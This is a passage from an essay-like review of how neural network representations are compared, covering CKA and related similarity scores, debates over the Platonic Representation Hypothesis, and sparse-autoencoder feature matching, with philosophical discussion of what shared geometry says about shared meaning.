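### The main scores

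Let $X$ be the table of one network's activity, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the table for another network that receives the same inputs. Researchers usually centre the data first by subtracting each column's average, so that adding a constant to a unit's activity doesn't change the score. In the formulas, $'$ swaps a table's rows and columns, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

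Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y'X\|^2}{\|X'X\|\;\|Y'Y\|}.$$

The table $Y'X$ has an entry for every pair of units, one from each network. The entry is far from 0 if the two units rise and fall together across the inputs, or if one rises as the other falls. The sum of the squared entries measures how much the two sets of units vary together, without needing to match individual units. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

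The same score can also be computed by comparing inputs instead of units. The table $XX'$ shows how similar each pair of inputs is within one network, and $YY'$ shows the same for the other. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment (2025)* explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables after centring. It is therefore closely related to Laakso and Cottrell's method.

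The other common scores work as follows.

- The distance correlation method is Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of two lists of distances. Neuroscientists often replace the straight-line distance with 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors.
- Linear prediction fits each unit of one network as a weighted sum of the other network's units. The score is the share of the variation that the fit explains, $1-\min_B\|X-YB\|^2/\|X\|^2$. Predicting $X$ from $Y$ can give a different score from predicting $Y$ from $X$.
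- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one network's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One common score is the average of the squared correlations.
- Procrustes alignment scales both clouds of points to the same overall size, then rotates or reflects one to bring it as close as possible to the other. The leftover is $\min_R\|Y-XR\|^2$, where $R$ is a rotation or reflection. Subtracting the leftover's share of $\|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2$ from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1.
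- Nearest-neighbour overlap lists the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each network, and averages the share of neighbours that appear in both lists.
- Soft matching pairs individual units across the networks and averages the correlations within the pairs. If one network has more units, it can split a unit between several partners.

The next table shows which changes to one network's activity leave each score the same.

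| Score | Reordering units | Rotating the cloud | Rescaling everything equally | Stretching some directions more than others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Same | Changes | Same | Same only if each stretch is along a single unit |
| Distance correlation (straight-line) | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Procrustes | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
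| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Same | Same | Same | Changes if the neighbours change |
| Linear prediction | Same | Same | Same | Same only for the predicting network |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Choosing a score therefore means deciding which differences don't matter. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the case. Some word vectors have axes that stand for scales, such as bright to dark. Rotating the vectors destroys that arrangement, so a score that ignores rotation would miss an important difference.

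### Four inputs and two networks

A small example shows how much the choice matters. The inputs are two mushrooms and two kinds of berry, which can be divided into pairs in three ways.

| Input | *a*: mushroom (1) or berry (−1) | *b*: poisonous (1) or edible (−1) | *c*: red (1) or not (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly agaric | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Button mushroom | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Deadly nightshade | −1 | 1 | −1 |
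| Redcurrant | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A "poison network" has two units, which carry *a* and *b*, and a "colour network" has two units, which carry *a* and *c*. Both networks separate mushrooms from berries, but the other distinction each one makes is completely different. No weighted sum of the colour network's units separates the poisonous items from the edible ones.

The dot product of a column with itself is 4, and the dot product of two different columns is 0. So $Y'X$ contains one 4 and three zeros, while $X'X$ and $Y'Y$ each contain two 4s. CKA is $16/(\sqrt{32}\times\sqrt{32})=0.5$, which seems reasonable for two networks that agree on one of two distinctions.

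Now suppose both networks carry *a* ten times as strongly. The shared entry grows from 4 to 400, and CKA becomes $160{,}000/160{,}016$, or 0.9999. The networks still differ on poison and colour exactly as much as before.

| Score | Equal strengths | *a* ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.5 | 0.9999 |
| Distance correlation | −0.5 | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Linear prediction | 0.5 | 0.99 |
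| CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overlap of two nearest neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soft matching | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance correlation starts negative because the poison network puts fly agaric furthest from redcurrant, while the colour network puts it furthest from nightshade. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on how many neighbours one counts. With one neighbour instead of two, it would be 1 in the right-hand column, because each mushroom is closest to the other mushroom and each berry to the other berry.

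Kornblith and colleagues give a formula that explains the jump in CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Here the $u_i$ are the separate patterns that one network's activity forms across the inputs, like *a* and *b*, and the $v_j$ are the other network's patterns. The overlap $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ is 1 if two patterns are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ measure how much of each network's variation a pattern accounts for. CCA adds up the same overlaps without weighting them by $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$. In the example, CKA gives the shared distinction a weight of 400 × 400 and the other distinction a weight of 4 × 4, which is 10,000 times smaller.

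So CKA weights distinctions by how much activity varies along them, which may have nothing to do with how much they matter to meaning. If the next layer multiplies the weak signal for poisonous versus edible by a large weight, that distinction could determine everything the network does. Shea's proposal to measure distances by the difference they make to the next layer would help here. Copying a signal across many units also increases its influence on CKA. If each network carried *a* at its original strength on 100 units instead of one, CKA would again be 0.9999. *Contravariance Theory (2026)* lists duplicated units and unequal scaling among the things that can change a raw CKA score without changing what the networks essentially share.

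### Why anyone would weigh by variance

Given this result, CCA may look like the better choice. Kornblith and colleagues argue against it on two grounds.

CCA stops distinguishing between networks when they have many units and the researcher has few inputs. Four centred inputs allow only three independent distinctions. Suppose one network carries these distinctions, *a*, *b* and *c*, at strengths 10, 1 and 0.01, and another carries them at 0.01, 1 and 10. CCA gives the two networks a perfect score of 1 because each carries all three distinctions, however weakly. CKA gives them 0.0001. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any score that no stretching can change has this problem once there are at least as many independent units as inputs.

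Their other reason is that strength isn't arbitrary in trained networks. Networks with different random starts tend to develop the same strong patterns, and training is sensitive to scale, since networks usually learn strong patterns first. To test the scores, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear prediction, and at most 10.6% with CCA.

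This is good evidence that CKA detects something that training reproduces. But in the same test on transformers, every score did reasonably well, and one version of CCA was among the best. The test also concerns depth rather than meaning. In the layer just before the output of the image networks, two copies shared only about 10 strong directions out of a possible 64, and the networks had to sort pictures into 10 categories. Much of the agreement may therefore be about the labels, which was also a problem with the colour networks.

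Weighting by variance also makes CKA easy to manipulate, as Davari and colleagues showed in 2023. According to *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026), they changed a network's activity in ways that disrupted the similarities between inputs but preserved what later processing could read from it. Klabunde and colleagues describe a case in which moving a single point lowers CKA from a perfect score to almost 0. To see why, suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over 100 dimensions and one of them is moved very far away. The direction of that point now accounts for nearly all the variation, so the formula gives a CKA of about 0.01 between the old cloud and the new one, although the other 999 points haven't moved.

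### High scores from different features

If every poisonous item in the mushroom example had been red and every edible one another colour, columns *b* and *c* would have been identical, and the poison network and the colour network would have had a perfect similarity score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that something similar can happen in full-sized networks.

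They trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, on ordinary photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships, and measured how far apart it put the categories. They then added a single pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended on the category. They chose the positions so that the distances between them matched the network's distances between categories, with a rank correlation above 0.9. If the network put cats near dogs, the cat pixel would tend to be near the dog pixel.

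Other copies of VGG-16, trained on the marked photographs, learned to rely entirely on the pixel. Their accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it. The original network ignored the pixel. Yet on marked photographs, the distance correlation between one of these copies and the original was about as high as between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the category distances, and it was low on photographs without the pixel.

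The copies in this experiment all started from the same pretrained weights, which might explain some of the similarity. But Dujmović and colleagues got the same kind of result when they compared networks that started from random weights with recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques. A network that relied only on a small white patch matched the monkeys' activity as well as a network trained on normal images did.

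In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, using only the way categories fall into larger groups. They put pixels for animate things near each other and, within that group, pixels for faces near each other. This was enough for a pixel network to match human brain activity as well as a normal network did. In real photographs, texture or colour could follow the same grouping, since cats look more like dogs than like ships in almost every respect. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that such a confound explains any published score.

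On the view that content depends on what a state responds to, the pixel network and the original network represent different things. Dujmović and colleagues note that a holist can reply that representing the same things consists only in having the same internal distances. But then the networks would share content when tested on marked photographs and not when tested on unmarked ones, although neither network changed between the tests. A holist would have to say which set of inputs reveals the networks' real concepts.

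*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks (2022)* adjusts CKA and the distance method to correct for similarity between the inputs themselves. The adjusted versions still ignore rotation and overall scale. They would probably not detect the telltale pixel, because one pixel barely affects how similar two whole photographs are.

### Low scores between equivalent networks

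Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth study the opposite error, in which two networks do the same thing equally well but have different geometries. In their simplest case, a network has four units, each of which responds most to its preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away.

Suppose one network has units that prefer north, east, south and west, and another has units that prefer north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Both receive north, east, south and west as inputs. In the first network, each input activates one unit, so the four activation vectors are all equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. In the second, each input activates two units, and neighbouring directions share one. The four vectors therefore form a flat square, with north closer to east than to south. CKA between the two networks on these inputs is 0.82, although a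 simple weighted sum of either network's activations can recover the exact direction.

They found the same effect in 1,000 small networks trained to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The units came to prefer particular angles, but chance determined where around the circle those angles fell. CKA between two networks dropped as the gap between their preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. How well a network reproduced the images was almost unrelated to its preferred angles, with a correlation of 0.03.

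The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. In the simplest case, the similarity between two inputs can vary by 0.5 with four units but by only about 0.02 with sixteen. More units don't always help, because training sometimes leaves a layer of 15 units with effectively only four. The two arrangements are also equivalent only if the task treats all directions alike. Words aren't interchangeable the way directions are, so I wouldn't expect this problem to be as serious for a language model's vocabulary as for rotated images.

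### Features that share units

Low scores can also arise because networks mix their features differently. A feature here is a direction in activation space that responds to something people can name, such as a cat's face. Many researchers think networks can represent more features than they have units because each unit can take part in several features, which they call superposition. For example, a single unit might respond to both cats and cars. Two networks could then have the same features but distribute them differently over their units.

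In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) worked out how this affects soft matching. Suppose a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and its best partner in the other network responds equally to that feature and two more. The two units correlate at only $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58, even though both networks have the feature.

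Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. With 32 units, both networks in a pair represented nearly all the features, but hardly any unit in one had a close counterpart in the other. To separate the features, they trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that rebuild a model's activity from a few active features at a time. Comparing these features instead of the units raised the similarity scores sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered them for the networks with 8, probably because the two networks in each of those pairs had kept different features.

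In two kinds of image network, the scores rose at three of the four layers tested and fell at the fourth. Linear prediction improved when the researchers used one network's autoencoder features to predict the other network's units. It usually got worse when they used autoencoder features for both networks, perhaps because the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up. A higher score after this treatment is therefore suggestive, but the autoencoder may have created or hidden some of the similarity.

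Longon and colleagues tested only scores that map one network's units onto another's. Since CKA ignores rotation, one might hope that it would be immune. But fitting many features into fewer units isn't a rotation, because some features have to overlap, and this changes the distances. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated the effect for networks that mix the same features at random. With $n$ independent, equally strong features and $m$ units in each network, the expected CKA is roughly

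$$\frac{m}{m+n}.$$

Two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would score only about 0.09. If few features are active at a time, all of them can still be recovered from either network. Liu and colleagues also found that two networks that share only some features can score higher than two that share all of them, if the second pair packs its features more tightly.

Random mixing is the worst case. Networks trained on similar data may pack their features in similar ways, and the real networks that Kornblith and colleagues compared were far more alike than this formula suggests. Still, if features are what carry content, a low CKA is weak evidence that two networks differ in content. Shea concluded the same about low scores from the distance method, for a different reason.

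### How far the scores disagree

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the scores on 35 image models trained on the same photographs. They grouped the models into six families by design and by whether the models had learned from labels. They then measured how well each score separated the families using $d'$, which is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities.

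| Score | Separation of families ($d'$) |
|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| CCA, weighted towards strong patterns | 1.55 |
| CCA, after dropping weak patterns | 1.02 |

Distance correlation, CKA and soft matching largely agreed about which models were alike. The two versions of CCA agreed with each other but much less with the other measures. Distance correlation and CKA are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring, so their close agreement isn't independent confirmation.

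The ranking shows which scores best detect how a model was built and trained, which may be the wrong test for shared meaning. If a supervised transformer and an older kind of image network recognise the same thousand categories, there is a good case that their states have largely the same contents, and that a score that separates them sharply is detecting something else. Wu and colleagues suggest that the information a weighted sum can extract may be more consistent across model families than the geometry, but they allow that the weaker separation could be a limitation of the scores.

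Combining all the scores separated the families far better, with a $d'$ of 12.42. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the combining method strengthens links between models with similar neighbours, which tends to push groups apart. Still, the improvement suggests that the scores contain different information and that no single score can replace the others.

### What a score can be evidence for

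Two networks get a perfect CKA score only when one network's centred cloud of points can be rotated, reflected and uniformly scaled to match the other's. *Contravariance Theory* notes that such a score does not guarantee a match on other inputs unless the tested inputs determine how the networks respond to the rest.

Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that CKA's values have no intuitive meaning, but we can calculate how much disagreement a given score allows. Suppose two networks share one distinction, and each also represents a second distinction that is unrelated to anything in the other. With a CKA of 0.99, the unshared distinction can account for about 9% of each network's variation, and with a CKA of 0.9, a quarter.

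Many small disagreements can lower CKA less than one large disagreement of the same total size. If each network had 100 weak distinctions of equal strength that the other lacked, they could account for 77% of its variation, and CKA would still be 0.9. This matters for meaning because many concepts differ only slightly from their neighbours, as a crow differs from a raven. A high score over a broad set of inputs may show only that both networks separate birds from furniture.

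These scores can still support a limited claim that two networks arrange a specified set of inputs alike, at a specified point in each network and within a specified tolerance. Extending the claim to other inputs requires testing them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how well similarities on one dataset carry over to another depends mainly on the models' training objective, and less on their design or size. The scores also need a baseline, because unrelated networks can score above 0 by chance.

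Whether a high similarity score is evidence of shared meaning depends on the choice of inputs. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using more varied datasets, running controlled experiments that separate features which normally occur together, and reporting the result as similar geometry rather than as similarity in general. For example, to test whether two networks share a concept of poison, a researcher would need to match photographs of poisonous and edible things by colour, shape and kind, then compare how the networks separate them within each matched group. A high score on that comparison would be much better evidence of a shared concept than a high score on a thousand assorted photographs.

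## Whether independently trained networks arrive at the same geometry

Networks that learned one small task from the same colour samples developed similar geometries. Since 2024, researchers have debated whether capable networks in general develop similar geometries, whatever data they learn from. If they do, Churchland could expect capable networks normally to share concepts.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

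*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover the world that casts them.

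"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places. The models that solved the most visual tasks were much alike, while the weaker ones varied more.

A vision model and a language model can't receive the same input, so Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten closest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to the listed pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text had more matches with the vision models.

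The highest overlap was 0.16 out of 1, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so models that perform more tasks have fewer representations to choose from. Larger models are more likely to get close to the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow.

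They also give a mathematical argument for one type of training. Suppose the world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one phrase. A network that learns which observations occur close together can end up with vectors whose dot products equal, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is how often $a$ occurs and $P(a\mid b)$ is how often it occurs near $b$. If sofas appear in 10% of scenes but in 30% of scenes with cats, $K$ is $\log 3$. The result is the same whether one counts pictures or phrases, so both networks get the same geometry.

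The argument fails if images and text carry different information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey a total solar eclipse and that a belief in free speech is hard to draw. In their tests, more detailed captions increased the overlap, which suggests that missing information explains part of the gap.

### How size alone can raise a score

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

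Width can raise a similarity score even when two networks share no geometry. If the networks have many units and are compared on few inputs, some units will correlate across the networks by chance. For two tables of unrelated random numbers with $n$ inputs and $d$ units each, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.11 for 128 units, 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. Nearest-neighbour overlap hardly has this problem, because its chance level with $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ however wide the networks are.

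Depth can also raise similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models allow 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their raw scores could rise even if the models had nothing in common.

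Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by finding out how high the scores go when the inputs don't correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs, so that pictures go with the wrong captions. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, with a new shuffle each time.
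5. Sort these results together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold, $\tau$.
6. If the real score $s$ is no higher than $\tau$, report 0. Otherwise report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$.

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1. Shuffling breaks only the pairing of inputs and leaves each model's width, depth and activation vectors unchanged, so it gives a fair estimate of the score that size alone produces.

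They applied this to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
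| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend weakened or vanished for scores that depend on the whole arrangement, but hardly changed for scores that depend only on neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They found the same difference between the two kinds of score when they compared video models with language models.

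After calibration, all 204 pairs still showed above-chance similarity on both kinds of score, but the increase in similarity with capability largely disappeared. Landau and Keren blur this distinction when they write that many of the reported alignment effects disappeared. The trend also persisted on at least one score, with a correlation of 0.45.

Gröger and colleagues also conclude that the models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. They used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of items, and many pairs of models scored no better than chance after calibration. But this version treats nearly all items as unrelated, so any two models score close to 1 before calibration, and it may be unable to detect agreement about distances. When they included more distant pairs of items, the models scored above chance again.

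### How fine the agreement is

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. In such a small collection, the nearest match for a photograph of a sports car might be any vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap of the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

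In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both are good matches. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so having more items to choose from doesn't alone explain the drop in overlap between vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is really agreement about broad categories.

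Short captions only partly explain why vision and language models agree less with each other than vision models do with one another. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write descriptions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models then agreed only 51–58% as well as vision models did with one another when measured by distance correlation, and 83–92% as well when measured by CKA, which gives more weight to the strongest distinctions.

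They also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It partly continued on tests closer to text prediction, but not on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted the new models' similarity to vision models less accurately than the average of those similarities did.

Language models agreed with one another in much finer detail. Six models from different families ordered the distances between descriptions within a single category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence against convergence between vision and language therefore gives little reason to doubt comparisons between two language models.

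### What shared neighbours would mean for the philosophers

Two networks can agree perfectly on neighbours while disagreeing on almost everything else. Suppose each one places six items along a line.

| | Cat | Dog | Rose | Tulip | Truck | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for one neighbour is 1. But network A puts animals closer to flowers and network B puts them closer to vehicles, and the correlation between the two networks' distances is only 0.04.

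On Churchland's view, the two networks have different concepts of a cat, because a concept's content depends on its position relative to all the others. If networks converge only on which concepts are closest to each other, they share only part of each concept's content, because its position relative to more distant concepts still differs.

The differential view fares better, since Grindrod and colleagues look for a shared list of neighbours. But the list has to be fairly short to tell words with different meanings apart. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the nearest 1% is 500 words, and "poison" and "medicine" might share most of them. The broad agreement between vision and language models would then be too coarse to show shared meaning, while the much finer agreement between language models might be enough.

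Shea can accept that networks A and B have the same contents, provided they use their clusters in the same way. O'Brien and Opie would find this harder to accept. If distances represent how similar things are, one network represents cats as more like roses and the other represents them as more like trucks, so at least one of them is wrong.

Fodor and Lepore would not be persuaded by either kind of agreement, because both concern vehicles, the states that carry meaning, rather than the meaning itself. Landau and Keren make a related point using Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose dogs usually cause a certain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case the response to the horse is a mistake, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, in which case it isn't. Two networks that both respond to the horse this way could match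 in every neighbour and every distance, and the match wouldn't show which of these the state represents.

### Language models compared with one another

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) found strong agreement between language models even on a score that depends on the whole arrangement. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They then compared the arrangement of these directions across 23 models, using a version of CKA that corrects for chance.

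Models from different families had an average similarity score of 0.78 in the late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Part of the similarity comes from the fixed vectors that each model uses to score possible next words, which reached 0.64 by themselves. When Murphy and Brostow removed whatever they could predict from word co-occurrence counts and an older set of word vectors, the score fell only to 0.72, so simple word statistics don't explain most of the agreement. The scores rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

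A high score doesn't show what the models have in common. They might both be sensitive to grammar, or only to particular words. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues examined this in 43 language models from 10 families in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024, since revised to cover newer models). They used about 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses, and described each sentence by 12 features, such as word frequency and the type of relative clause. For example, "the boy who saw the girl" and "the boy whom the girl saw" contain different types of relative clause.

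For each layer, the researchers learned a weight for each feature so that differences in the features best predicted the distances between the sentences' activation vectors. They then shuffled one feature at a time and used the drop in prediction accuracy to measure that feature's importance to the layer. These importances form the layer's "linguistic signature", and two models count as alike if their signatures change in similar ways from layer to layer.

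In many models, the type of relative clause and its place in the sentence mattered most in the middle layers. Models with different architectures could have similar signatures. One layer of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, had its closest match in Mamba-790M, which isn't a transformer and is about a ninth of the size. The same Pythia layer had its worst match in Qwen3-4B, another transformer. The type of relative clause dominated in the Pythia and Mamba layers but mattered little in the Qwen3 layer.

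Jalouzot and colleagues then tested which facts about the models best predicted how similar their signatures were. Release date was the best predictor, followed by model family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers were weaker predictors, and whether the model was a transformer added little. If scale were driving all models towards a single endpoint, size should have been a stronger predictor.

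Release date stands in for many things that changed together over the years and could make models similar, including designs, training methods and probably data. The results also come from only one grammatical construction, so they show more about how models handle grammar than about whether the models share a concept of a cat.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues attribute this convergence to networks learning about the same world. In their best small example, they measured how often colours occur near each other in photographs. The arrangement of colours they derived from these frequencies resembled both human colour perception and the arrangement of colour words in language models.

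Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, tested a similar idea with artificial languages. They generated each sentence from an abstract tree with four levels. Two languages shared the rules for the upper levels but had different rules and symbols for the lower ones, so they had no words in common. Separate transformers trained on each language arranged translated sentences in similar ways in their middle layers. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels.

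This shows that a common hidden structure can produce similar geometry without any shared text. But the researchers built that structure into both languages, and the networks had the same design. In real text, the common structure could be the world or the way people think and write about it.

Murphy and Brostow studied 19 image classifiers that had never received any text. They fitted a rotation between each classifier and each language model using some of the class names, then used it to carry over the directions for other classes. In each of the 437 pairs, adding a carried-over direction made the receiving model favour the right class on average, but the effect was only about a fifth as strong as with the model's own direction. The classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named. Image models trained without labels showed no such agreement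 with language models. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the agreement requires training on a meaningful output. It may also come from the human categories rather than from the visible world.

Shared text is another possible cause. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found that concepts on related topics clustered reliably in three of four models, but true synonyms with dissimilar wording did so in only one. We would expect this if the models had mainly learned which words occur together. With only four models, this is weak evidence, and Murphy and Brostow's 0.72 is evidence against this explanation.

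The same paper concludes that convergence depends on architecture, whereas Jalouzot and colleagues found that architecture explained little. Their result is more convincing because their sample was larger, though they tested only grammar. Architecture does contribute something, since models still scored 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones but kept each model's word vectors. This happens because the residual stream carries information straight through the layers.

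Training goals also affect how similar the networks' geometries are. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, notes that two networks trained to classify the same images must both learn to group cats with dogs and separate them from vehicles, however different their designs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the choice of test inputs also contributes to the similarity.

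Models may also resemble one another because some learned from others. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs, and web text now includes a good deal that language models wrote. Jalouzot and colleagues describe two of the model families they studied, Llama-3.2 and Ministral-3, as distilled, but they did not test whether distillation made models more alike. The strong effect of release date could arise because newer models learned from the same older ones, but many other changes could explain it too. A direct test would compare models that differ only in whether their training data included other models' outputs.

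In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks share a geometry but reject the Platonic explanation. They point out that the geometry could come from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from the conditions of life on Earth. More agreement among models trained on human data can't rule out the last two, since every such model learns from what people on Earth have recorded.

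### Whether overlapping data matters

Independently trained networks may learn from much the same text. Their agreement is then weak evidence about anything beyond that text, just as two newspapers printing the same agency report don't independently confirm it. This is a serious problem for the claim that networks are learning the structure of reality.

Overlapping training data is much less of a problem if the question is only whether the networks share meanings. Two children who learn the word "mammal" from the same teacher may well mean the same thing by it, partly because they had the same teacher. On views that tie meaning to its causes, the overlap even makes shared meaning more likely, because the words in both networks trace back to the same speakers and the same things.

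But the models' training data overlaps, which limits how far the results generalise. Calvo Garzón's example of the dog breeder and the novice was about learners with very different experience, so models trained on similar web text don't test it. A better test would be to train one model on veterinary records and another on novels, then compare how they arrange the same sentences about dogs.

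## Whether single features can be matched between models

A CKA score compares whole representation spaces, so it doesn't identify which concepts two models share or which only one has. Two language models can score 0.78, for example, and we still can't tell from the score whether both have a concept of poison. To identify these concepts, researchers try to match features one by one, after first separating the features that share units.

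### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. Its single hidden layer is much wider than the activation vectors it learns to rebuild. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into $z$, a list with one number per feature, most of them 0. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number in $z$ and adds the results to get $\hat h$, which should be close to $h$.

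The autoencoder could do this by copying its input, so training also has to keep $z$ sparse. Older designs add a penalty proportional to the sum of the numbers in $z$. The newer TopK design keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to 0.

Suppose a layer of two units carries three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and only one feature is active at a time. When the layer's activity is (2, 0), an autoencoder takes the dot product of this vector with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. It then replaces the negative numbers with 0, which leaves only the first feature active, and its decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), the original vector. The autoencoder can separate the three features even though the first unit responds to all of them.

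Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and usually have a language model write a label for it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fired on descriptions of the bridge in different languages and on pictures of it.

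### Matching features that fire together

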